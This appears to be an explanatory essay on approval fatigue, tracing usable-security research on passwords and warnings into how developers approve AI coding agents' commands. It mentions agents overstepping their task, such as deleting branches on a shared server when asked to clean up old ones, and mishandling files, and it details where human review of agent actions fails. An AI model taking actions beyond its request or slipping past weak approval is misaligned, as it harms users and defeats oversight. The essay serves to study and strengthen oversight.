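# Security as a Secondary Task and Human Approval of AI Agent Actions

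## What the 1999 studies found

Usable security research studies how people use protective measures such as passwords, encryption and warning messages, and why they often use them badly or not at all. One of its oldest ideas is that people use computers to get work done, and keeping the computer safe comes second. This idea now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents wait for a person's approval before taking an action.

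Suppose a developer is fixing a bug with a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Just as the developer works out which function returns the wrong value, the agent asks for permission to run a command, for the fortieth time that afternoon. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example of such a message in its documentation. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?", followed by a choice of answers. The developer may or may not read the message before pressing a key and returning to the bug.

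Forty is a realistic number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that a single request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of these messages, and that 15 of the 21 production agents examined in April 2026 had approval steps of this kind. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recounts how Claude Code asked for permission to read server logs a fourteenth time, in the middle of a software release, after the developer had approved the same command several times in that session. Some products have since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have started since 14 August 2026 with an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. On those plans, this situation now arises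 mostly for people who choose manual approval.

A permission prompt is a message in which an agent stops and asks a person to allow or refuse one action. When a developer uses an agent to fix a bug, fixing the bug is the primary task, and judging the agent's command is a secondary task needed to keep that work safe. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001), in *Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, draw much the same distinction between "fundamental" tasks and the "enabling" tasks that people must complete first. Answering a permission prompt is an enabling task because the agent can't continue without a response.

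A developer can approve a dangerous command because they did not read the prompt, or because they read it carefully but did not recognize the danger. The two papers that people usually cite for the idea that security comes second differ in how relevant they are to each problem. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether people could use an encryption program when they were trying to. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied why employees broke password rules.

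### What makes security software hard to use

Whitten and Tygar started from a definition. Security software is usable, in their sense, if the people who are supposed to use it reliably become aware of the security tasks they need to perform, can figure out how to perform them, do not make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. Ordinary software can get by with less, because people can learn a word processor by trying things out. Whitten and Tygar argued that five properties of security rule this out:

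- The unmotivated user: people usually want to send email or browse the web, and they put off learning about security, assume that it is working, or give up on it when it becomes too annoying.
- Abstraction: security policies are systems of abstract rules about who may have access to what, which programmers take for granted and many other people find alien.
- Lack of feedback: software cannot easily show people whether their settings are right, because the settings are complex and only the user knows what he or she really wants.
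- The barn door: once someone has left a secret unprotected, even for a short time, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not already read it.
- The weakest link: an attacker needs only one error, so users have to attend to every part of their security and not just the parts they happen to come across.

Most of this carries over to permission prompts with little change. If a developer allows an agent to upload a file of passwords, refusing the next upload does not make those passwords secret again, even if the developer's previous thirty-nine decisions were sound. The point about feedback also applies. Software struggles to check a person's choices because whether a deletion was wanted, for example, depends on what the user had in mind. This is also a reason to ask the person at all.

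To test their view that good ordinary design was not enough, Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0, a program with an attractive interface for encrypting and signing email. PGP gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, and only that person's private key can decrypt it. The private key also produces a digital signature, which others can use to check who sent the message.

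The twelve participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, and none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography beforehand. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's secret proposed itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. To do this, they had to create a key pair, get the colleagues' public keys, make their own public key available, and sign and encrypt the message with the right keys. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. A researcher posed as the colleagues and answered questions by email, saying as little as was plausible.

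Four of the twelve participants sent the team a correctly encrypted and signed message, though two of them needed fairly explicit hints from the researcher. Three sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two of these realised it immediately, but the third appeared to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically. The most common mistake, made by seven participants, was to encrypt the message with only their own public keys, so that their colleagues could not open it. One participant misunderstood the scheme so thoroughly that he created new key pairs for his colleagues.

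A smaller result is closer to the situation of someone facing a permission prompt. Eight participants got their colleagues' public keys from a public server, where an impostor could in principle have placed false ones. Only three of the eight showed any concern about whether to trust the keys, and none of those three used the ratings that PGP displayed to help them decide. One was still distressed when the session ended, because she saw that she had to make this decision but had no way to make it.

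### What the PGP test leaves open

Whitten and Tygar's experiment measured how difficult it was for participants to sign and encrypt a message. It could not show that users treat security as a secondary goal, though people often cite the paper as experimental proof of this. Whitten and Tygar told the participants to sign and encrypt the message, so security was part of the assigned task, and the participants had little else to do for an hour and a half. The sentence about secondary goals belongs to the unmotivated user property, a plausible premise that Whitten and Tygar put forward before the test and supported with everyday observation.

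Whitten and Tygar recognised this hazard, writing that a tester who directly asks people to perform a security task learns nothing about whether the software would have made them aware of it in real life. They also warned that ordinary usability tests can treat security as the user's primary goal and so reach faulty conclusions. In terms of their own definition, the PGP test provides a good deal of evidence about whether people can figure out tasks and avoid dangerous errors, but rather little about awareness, though several participants never realised that they needed other people's keys. The success rate of one third should also be treated with caution, because the test had twelve participants and was meant to find severe design problems, not to estimate how many people in general would fail.

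Still, the result is in one way worse than the usual reading suggests. Most of these participants failed even though security was their primary task, because concentrating on it did not give them the understanding they lacked.

A later experiment came much closer to testing the premise. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn to write the registration code for a social network, which took some of them most of a working day. They told ten students to store the users' passwords securely. They told the other ten only that the study was about the usability of programming frameworks, so those students had to think of security themselves.

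None of the ten students without the security instruction stored the passwords securely. Of the ten who had the instruction, seven hashed the passwords, storing a scrambled value in place of each one, and four of those seven met the researchers' standard for secure storage. Lack of knowledge does not explain the gap. Five of the uninstructed students left the passwords in plain text even though their framework had a built-in function for secure storage and all five could explain hashing in some depth in interviews afterwards. Most of the uninstructed group said that the task had not required security or that they had not known it did, and one student noticed the omission only when filling in the final questionnaire.

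This is better evidence for the premise than anything in the PGP test, though it has limits. The sample was small and from a single university, and the students knew that no real passwords were at stake. Some said they would have done more in a company, or would have expected a supervisor to ask for secure storage. Naiakshina and colleagues may therefore have partly observed students following instructions. Instructions don't explain all of the results, though, because three of the ten students who were told to store the passwords securely stored them in plain text anyway, and one of them gave laziness as the reason.

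### Why employees worked around password rules

Adams and Sasse studied people doing their real jobs. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company they call Organisation A and the rest from users in organisations around the world. They then held 30 interviews in Organisation A and Organisation B, a company in the construction sector. The rising cost of resetting forgotten passwords in Organisation A had prompted the study.

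"Users Are Not the Enemy" identified four factors that shaped how people handled passwords. The first was the number of passwords. Employees needed different ones for different systems and had to change them often, so they had more than they could remember. The second was password content. Few employees knew what made a password strong, and one thought a stranger would have little chance of guessing his wife's maiden name. The third was whether the rules fit the way people worked. Staff in Organisation A worked in groups and wanted shared passwords, which the company did not allow, while staff in Organisation B objected to a departmental policy of group passwords for personal information such as email. The fourth was what employees believed about threats and the sensitivity of information. Many rated personnel files as sensitive and customer databases as less so, and one manager doubted that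 hacking was a problem because he had never seen any.

Half of the questionnaire respondents reported writing their passwords down in some form. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so no respondent denied doing it. The much-quoted figure is therefore a minimum for this group, and the study doesn't show how many of the others did the same.

Adams and Sasse described the relationship between employees and security departments as a vicious circle. The departments told employees as little as possible, following the military principle that a security mechanism is easier to attack when more people know about it. Employees therefore had a vague idea of what the rules were for, and found that following them got in the way of what they called their real work. They wrote passwords down, shared them or chose simple ones. The departments concluded that users were "inherently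 insecure" and introduced stricter rules. Those rules took more effort to follow, which led to more workarounds.

Monthly password changes, which are meant to limit the damage when a password is stolen and nobody notices, show how this worked in practice. One employee said he could not remember the new password, so he wrote it on a note in his drawer. Everyone knew about the note, and he said he might as well stick it on the screen. Adams and Sasse judged that rules of this kind lowered the security of the whole organisation. Their evidence is what employees said about their own behaviour. They did not compare the strength of passwords before and after a rule changed, so the circle is a well-supported explanation and not a measured effect. Sasse (2017), in *Can We Make People Value IT security?*, a lecture given nearly two decades later, described the same sequence, in which impossible demands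 on memory lead to workarounds, and workarounds lead employees to stop believing in or respecting security.

### Secondary does not mean careless

Adams and Sasse found that most of the people they studied were security-conscious when they saw a need, for instance because a threat was obvious or because they regarded the information as sensitive. They wrote their paper to counter the view that users do not care about security. At Organisation B, physical and computer security were both poor, and employees could see the threats for themselves. Adams and Sasse reported that users there showed "exemplary behavior" with their own passwords.

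They gave no figures for "most" or "exemplary", and a technology company and a construction company differ in many ways besides the visibility of threats, so the comparison cannot prove that visible danger made the difference. It is strong evidence, though, against the idea that users are careless by nature. Careless people would have had no reason to guard their own passwords in a company that did so little to protect anything, and they would not have complained, as staff in Organisation B did, that a shared password left their email open to colleagues.

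"Secondary" describes the order of a person's goals. The developer in the opening scene may care a great deal about the project's safety and still be thinking about the bug when the fortieth prompt appears. Developers who are careful with one part of their work are not always careful with another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

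## Why people stop reading security prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to permission prompts as they accumulate. The term describes this decline but doesn't explain it. Researchers studying passwords, licence agreements and app permissions had developed several explanations long before AI agents became common. People may skip a prompt because it conflicts with their work, because they have used up the effort they are willing to put into security, because reading it is not worth their time, or because they have learned to press the button without thinking. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person, but each suggests a different remedy.

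### Conflicting goals

Sasse and colleagues give the example of an aircraft designer who uses six computer systems. Company policy requires a different password for each, the systems accept only strong passwords, and she has to change them every month. One Sunday at work, she can't remember the password for some of her files and finds nobody to help, so she misses an important deadline and her boss reprimands her. After that she keeps her passwords on a note under her mouse mat, where an industrial spy working as a contract cleaner finds them and uses them to download confidential drawings.

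The designer is an illustration, and Sasse and colleagues cite no source for her case, but their records from the telecoms company BT support the same point. BT's security staff blamed the rising number of password resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", employees who asked for six or more resets a month. But in six months of helpdesk logs, everyone else accounted for 91.7% of the resets. In a separate questionnaire, 144 BT employees reported having an average of 16 passwords each.

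Sasse and colleagues argue that people who can't see how an enabling task benefits them skip it when possible and resent it otherwise. Developers can skip only part of a permission prompt, because they have to answer it but can do so without reading it.

They propose designing security around the work. Designers should find out how often people perform each task, how fast they need to be and what happens when a check fails. If a password reset takes 15 minutes and an important customer wants a quote now, employees will borrow a colleague's password. The equivalent for an agent would be to make refusing a command easy, for instance by having the agent propose a safer one when the developer says no. More training would have done little for the aircraft designer, because she could not follow the rules and still get to her files. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126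 employees, also pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work in employees' explanations of why they broke the rules.

### The compliance budget

A conflict between goals can arise at the first prompt, so it does not explain why attention declines. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offer an explanation in *The Compliance Budget*. They asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or did not comply with security policies. The answers depended on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the employees themselves, and on what they thought the drawbacks and benefits were for the organisation. They argue that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls, much as spending stops when a budget runs out.

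Sasse's lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, note that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and that it accumulates across different tasks, such as managing passwords, encrypting files and installing updates. The burdens she lists include the effort of restarting the primary task after an interruption. A permission prompt that takes two seconds to answer may therefore feel much more burdensome to a developer who was holding the logic of a bug in mind.

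If people have only limited effort for security, each prompt has to be judged alongside everything else that draws on that effort. A prompt about a harmless action uses up effort that the developer may need for a dangerous one an hour later, and a forced password change that morning may have used up some already. The remedy is to remove low-value prompts, even when each takes little time, so that people have effort left for the decisions where it does the most good.

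The budget is a useful comparison, but it isn't a measurement. Seventeen interviews can show that employees think about security in terms of effort, but not how large the budget is, how quickly it recovers or whether a developer reaches the limit after ten prompts or a hundred.

### When reading does not pay

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice, because following the advice costs them more than the attacks do.

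One of Herley's calculations concerns phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. He takes an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users each year and assumes that each victim spends 10 hours sorting out the damage. That averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for signs of fraud for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year. Even if the precaution worked perfectly, it would take about 164 times as much time as the problem.

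The calculation leaves out stolen money, but Herley found that users seldom bore that loss. American banks generally reimbursed customers, and federal rules capped liability for most unauthorised transfers at $50 for customers who reported the loss within two days, even if they had been negligent.

The 0.37% figure comes from a population in which some people already take precautions, so it may understate what would happen if nobody did. Herley also infers from people's rejection of advice that following it takes more effort than it is worth. By that reasoning, any ignored advice can look like bad advice, and laziness becomes hard to distinguish from good judgement. His argument is strongest where he has independent estimates of both the effort and the benefit, as with phishing.

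The same reasoning applies to a permission prompt, as an invented example shows. Let *p* be the chance that the action is dangerous, *d* the chance that reading the prompt reveals the danger, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead and *c* the time it takes to read. Reading pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one action in 2,000 is dangerous, and that reading a prompt takes 20 seconds and reveals the danger half the time. Then *p* × *d* is 1 in 4,000, and the loss must exceed 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours of work, for reading to be worth the time. Wiping a customer database would probably cause a loss that large, but deleting a folder the developer could rebuild in an hour would cause a far smaller one.

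Whether reading a prompt is worth the time also depends on whose time counts. Suppose a dangerous action causes 100 hours of work, 5 for the developer and 95 for colleagues and customers. If everyone's time counts, reading a prompt takes 20 seconds and saves 90 on average. If only the developer's time counts, it saves just 4.5 seconds. A developer who considers only their own time will therefore approve the action without reading the prompt, and any loss will fall mostly on the employer or the customer.

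Each term in the formula suggests a remedy. If a filter removed nine in ten of the harmless prompts, *p* would rise to about 1 in 200, and reading would be worth the time for any loss above roughly two and a quarter hours. Shorter prompts would lower *c*. An employer could make the developer answerable for more of the loss, or give the decision to someone who already is. In a similar spirit, Herley recommends measuring how often people actually come to harm, directing advice at those most at risk, and withdrawing advice that no longer helps.

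The term *d*, the chance that a developer who reads a prompt will recognise a dangerous command, connects inattention to lack of understanding. If a developer could never recognise a dangerous command, *d* would be zero and reading would not be worthwhile, however large the possible loss. Some people who skip prompts may have found that reading them didn't help.

### Accepting out of habit

Unlike the explanations so far, habituation does not require people to make any kind of choice. Their response to a signal weakens as it is repeated without consequence.

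*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw a consent dialog. Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions, varying, among other things, the politeness of the request and whether the button text made clear that the choice was voluntary. Polite requests and buttons that stressed free choice reduced consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase it. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to separate considered answers from automatic ones, and concluded that people had presumably learned from years of licence agreements to accept anything that looked like one.

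That conclusion is an inference, since the supposed training took place before the experiment began. But the study was large enough that the effect of wording and appearance is hard to dismiss, and its participants had chosen to use a privacy tool.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied a prompt closer to those that agents use. Android phones then listed the permissions an app wanted, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, on the last page before installation. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app. Because people tend to exaggerate their interest in security, the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security. After each participant passed the permissions page, the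 researchers asked what had been on it.

Four of the 24 participants in this part of the analysis had looked at the permissions. Ten did not know that permissions existed, and the other ten knew that the page listed them but had not looked. Three of this last group volunteered that they had stopped reading permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest warning fatigue as a possible reason, because about 90% of apps displayed such a list. One woman said she used to worry about apps that asked for her location, but so many asked that she gradually stopped caring.

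Habituation explains the behaviour of those three participants well, but it is a weaker explanation for the ten who had never noticed the permissions, because they had never paid attention to them in the first place. Two of the ten knew that they were accepting some sort of agreement, but took it for legal terms and had never read it. They may have carried over a habit from licence agreements, as Böhme and Köpsell's results would suggest.

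Participants also had trouble understanding the permissions. In the online survey, only eight of 302 people correctly answered all three of their questions about what particular permissions allowed. In the coffee shop, participants looked at the permissions of an app they already used, and the researchers asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Even refusing an app did not always reflect understanding. Of the five participants who gave details about cancelling an installation over its permissions, two could explain few or none of the permissions they were shown.

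Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carried no clear risk and describing the others by what could go wrong. "Full Internet access", for example, might become "use your data plan". Android's designers had put all the permissions on one page at installation because they feared that repeated prompts during use would teach people to say OK to everything. Most people dismissed that page too, which casts doubt on whether changing the timing of prompts is enough to make people read them.

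Studies of cookie notices suggest another remedy, making the automatic answer a safe one. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. When every use of their data was off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed every use. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried to interrupt the habit with coloured buttons, information about other people's choices and a timer. In their experiment with 167 participants, none of these had a statistically significant effect on which button people pressed, but switching tracking off by default significantly reduced acceptance.

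A safe default is harder to arrange for a permission prompt than for a cookie notice. Visitors rarely lose anything by refusing cookies, but refusing a command stops the agent, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to override the default every time. Developers who approve more and read less may be habituated, or they may have learned, correctly, that the agent seldom does anything wrong. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) weighs these two explanations in reviews of code written by agents.

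### Browser warnings that people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested outside the laboratory whether people click through nearly every security warning, as they would if only habit and impatience guided them. It used anonymised data from Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox on how people responded to 25.4 million warnings, almost all of them in May and June 2013. Malware and phishing warnings appeared when a site was on a list of dangerous sites. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity, either because an attacker was intercepting the connection or, often, because the site's owner had configured it incorrectly.

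| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Akhawe and Felt thought these users might be less cautious than average because they had agreed to share their data. If so, people in general ignored the warnings even less often than the study found.

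Click-through rates of 90% and above for SSL warnings come from laboratory studies of older browsers. In a 2009 experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 90% of participants clicked through the warning for their bank's website in both Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. For a library's website, 95% clicked through in Firefox 2 and 100% in Internet Explorer 7. With the redesigned warning in Firefox 3, the rates fell to 55% for the bank and 60% for the library. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of their participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The field data contain no click-through rate above 90%. The SSL error that Chrome users dismissed most often, a certificate from an untrusted issuer, had a rate of 81.8%.

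Researchers working on agents still cite Akhawe and Felt's study for opposing claims. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite it once to support the claim that people habituate to consent dialogs and accept them automatically, and once to support the claim that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. The second claim is much closer to what Akhawe and Felt concluded.

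Part of the variation fits Herley's argument. Almost all malware and phishing warnings were accurate, and people usually obeyed them. SSL warnings were often false alarms, and people ignored them more. Herley had said that he knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. But the warnings also looked different, so the field data cannot show how much of the gap came from accuracy and how much from design.

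The gap in click-through rates between the two browsers' SSL warnings may have a simpler cause, which is that Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns away from one site but accepts the warning on another and visits it nine times. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one warning of two) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten). The approval rate for permission prompts, the share of all prompts that people allow, has the same weakness, because a developer who approves one harmless command forty times has made roughly one decision but is counted as giving forty approvals.

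The number of clicks needed to pass a browser warning explained little about how often people passed it. Chrome required two clicks to pass a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet people clicked through more often in Chrome. Firefox's SSL warning required three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary, which is a reason to doubt that a second "Are you sure?" would make a developer read a command.

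Akhawe and Felt's study found signs of fatigue. Untrusted issuers caused 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and about half of the recorded clicks through those warnings came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings. People clicked through these less often (57.4% of the time) and more slowly, with half of the recorded clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. The researchers had too little data on most individuals to follow them over time, so they could not show that any one person's attention had declined.

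*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a much smaller study, shows how a warning can work even when people don't fully understand it. The study observed how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities responded to security notifications. When a browser warned of an insecure connection, five participants chose "Back to safety" and none continued to the site. One of the five had said she would click the link to continue, then admitted that she didn't know what it did. The sample is too small to establish a rate, and one participant switched tabs and said she didn't really care. But the button offered a safe way out that required no technical judgement, which few permission prompts can do.

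Technical skill did not reliably protect users in the browser data. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special defence against phishing. People testing the earliest, least stable version of Chrome clicked through 54.8% of its malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt assumed, but did not test, that these users were more skilled. They suggested that skilled users might feel more confident in their computers' security, be more curious about blocked sites or find the warnings patronising.

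## What people do when a coding agent asks for approval

Claude Code originally read files without asking, but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), this was workable only because the average user was a developer, who could read such commands and was likely to judge them accurately. Approval fatigue still appeared within weeks.

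Anthropic usually cites the approval rate as evidence of that fatigue. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but took such a high rate as a sign that many users were approving them by reflex.

### Approval rate and catch rate

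People who approve 97% of an agent's actions may be reviewing them poorly, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If 97% of the actions were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Safety depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that the reviewer refuses.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and 30 of the actions are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those 30 has an approval rate of 97% and catches every dangerous action. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, about one of the 30 dangerous actions.

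Dangerous actions are probably much rarer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The model judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. The paper's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is often what the user wanted. The rarer dangerous actions are, the less the approval rate shows about whether users catch them. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier break-even example, a reviewer who catches every dangerous action will have an approval rate only 0.05 percentage points lower than one who catches none. Nearly all of the 3% of prompts that users refuse would then be for safe actions. Users might refuse those because they had changed their minds or preferred another command.

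### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so a general reluctance to overrule the agent doesn't explain the high approval rate for commands.

The gap fits the idea that security is a secondary task, because a plan for fixing a bug is part of the primary task. The survey by Wu and colleagues shows a similar pattern in developers' reasons for stepping in while an agent worked. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

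A simpler explanation is that plans need revision more often than commands. A plan contains many decisions, any of which the user may dislike, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. Most single commands need no changes. The same explanation could apply to the survey answers, because agents probably misunderstand tasks more often than they try to destroy something. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing how many of the plans and commands deserved to be refused, which Anthropic does not report. Still, 65% of developers in the same survey wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

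### How users avoid the prompts

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. They can set standing rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about every action of a given kind. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

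Few of these rules were narrow. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent. An agent that may not delete a folder with a shell command can write a short Python program to delete it, and the interpreter rule allows that program to run.

Other users turned the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

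The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it counts only the prompts that people see. Standing rules remove prompts for the commands users were most willing to approve, and the people least interested in reviewing can turn prompts off entirely, which excludes them from the count. Both should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, but Anthropic's figure rose. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently.

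Turning prompts off isn't always careless. Anthropic supplies a ready-made isolated environment where Claude Code can run unattended without access to the rest of the user's machine, and skipping the prompts there is the intended use. Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in isolation.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users are more likely than new users to stop approving actions one by one. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

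The same study found that users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concluded that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

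That is a better description than neglect, since people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. Anthropic also offers other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval is the default, so some of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different all along from those who gave up after ten.

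It is less clear that watching the agent protects anyone from dangerous actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already uploaded a secret, which is an example of the barn door problem that Whitten and Tygar described. Anthropic called this method fallible in its May 2026 post, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent has gone off track, which is harder with longer, more ambitious commands.

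Wu and colleagues looked for evidence that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated in other ways, but found none. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey did not test whether they watched the agent more closely while it worked, the kind of compensation that Anthropic's data suggest.

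### A dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring the catch rate requires actions that are known to be dangerous. For an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

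The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue but does not establish it, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is therefore between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was randomised. If it was not, the testers who saw it after that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

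Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the result. Of the testers who saw the command early, before many prompts could have tired them, about 83% approved it. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts at work, or they may not have recognised the danger. The setting may also have made them careless. They were being paid to complete a task on code that wasn't their own, so they had little to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers might well be more careful with a real customer database.

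Real catch rates could also be lower. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while many harmful actions look reasonable. The caption on Anthropic's chart describes the testers as "paid developers", but they may have been more careful than developers usually are because they knew someone was assessing their work. Anthropic also used the experiment to justify a product decision, so a replication by someone with no stake in the result would be valuable.

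### When spotting danger is the whole task

The 1,053 testers may have approved the command because they didn't read it or because they didn't understand it, and the published results do not separate the two. A rough comparison is a browser game in which players had nothing to do except approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which the game's developer published on scalex.dev in August 2026, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player approved one threat in three.

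| Kind of threat | Example | Threats approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package with a deceptive name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players approved only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of their clearly dangerous ones. The comparison is loose because the game warned players to expect threats and showed them constantly, many players had come from a technology forum, and the two sets of commands may have differed in difficulty. Still, the large gap suggests that many people can recognise obvious danger when they are looking for it, and that inattention explains much of the experiment's result.

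Attention was not enough to catch subtler threats. Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever instruction the project has stored under the name "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The agent's log showed this just above the prompt, so careful players could have caught it, but in real work a developer might have to open several files to find out. Just under half of the players approved another command, which would have displayed a settings file. Some developers keep secret keys in that file and others keep nothing sensitive there, so neither approving nor denying the command was right for everyone.

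Looking for danger also led players to refuse harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files the project can rebuild. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. A developer this suspicious at work would keep stopping the agent for no reason.

Some dangerous actions can be recognised only by the user. One kind is overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent found the copies on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The user knows which copies they meant, but can catch a mistake only if they notice that the command targets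 the shared server.

### What goes wrong, in users' own reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. They excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses not yet shown to have caused harm.

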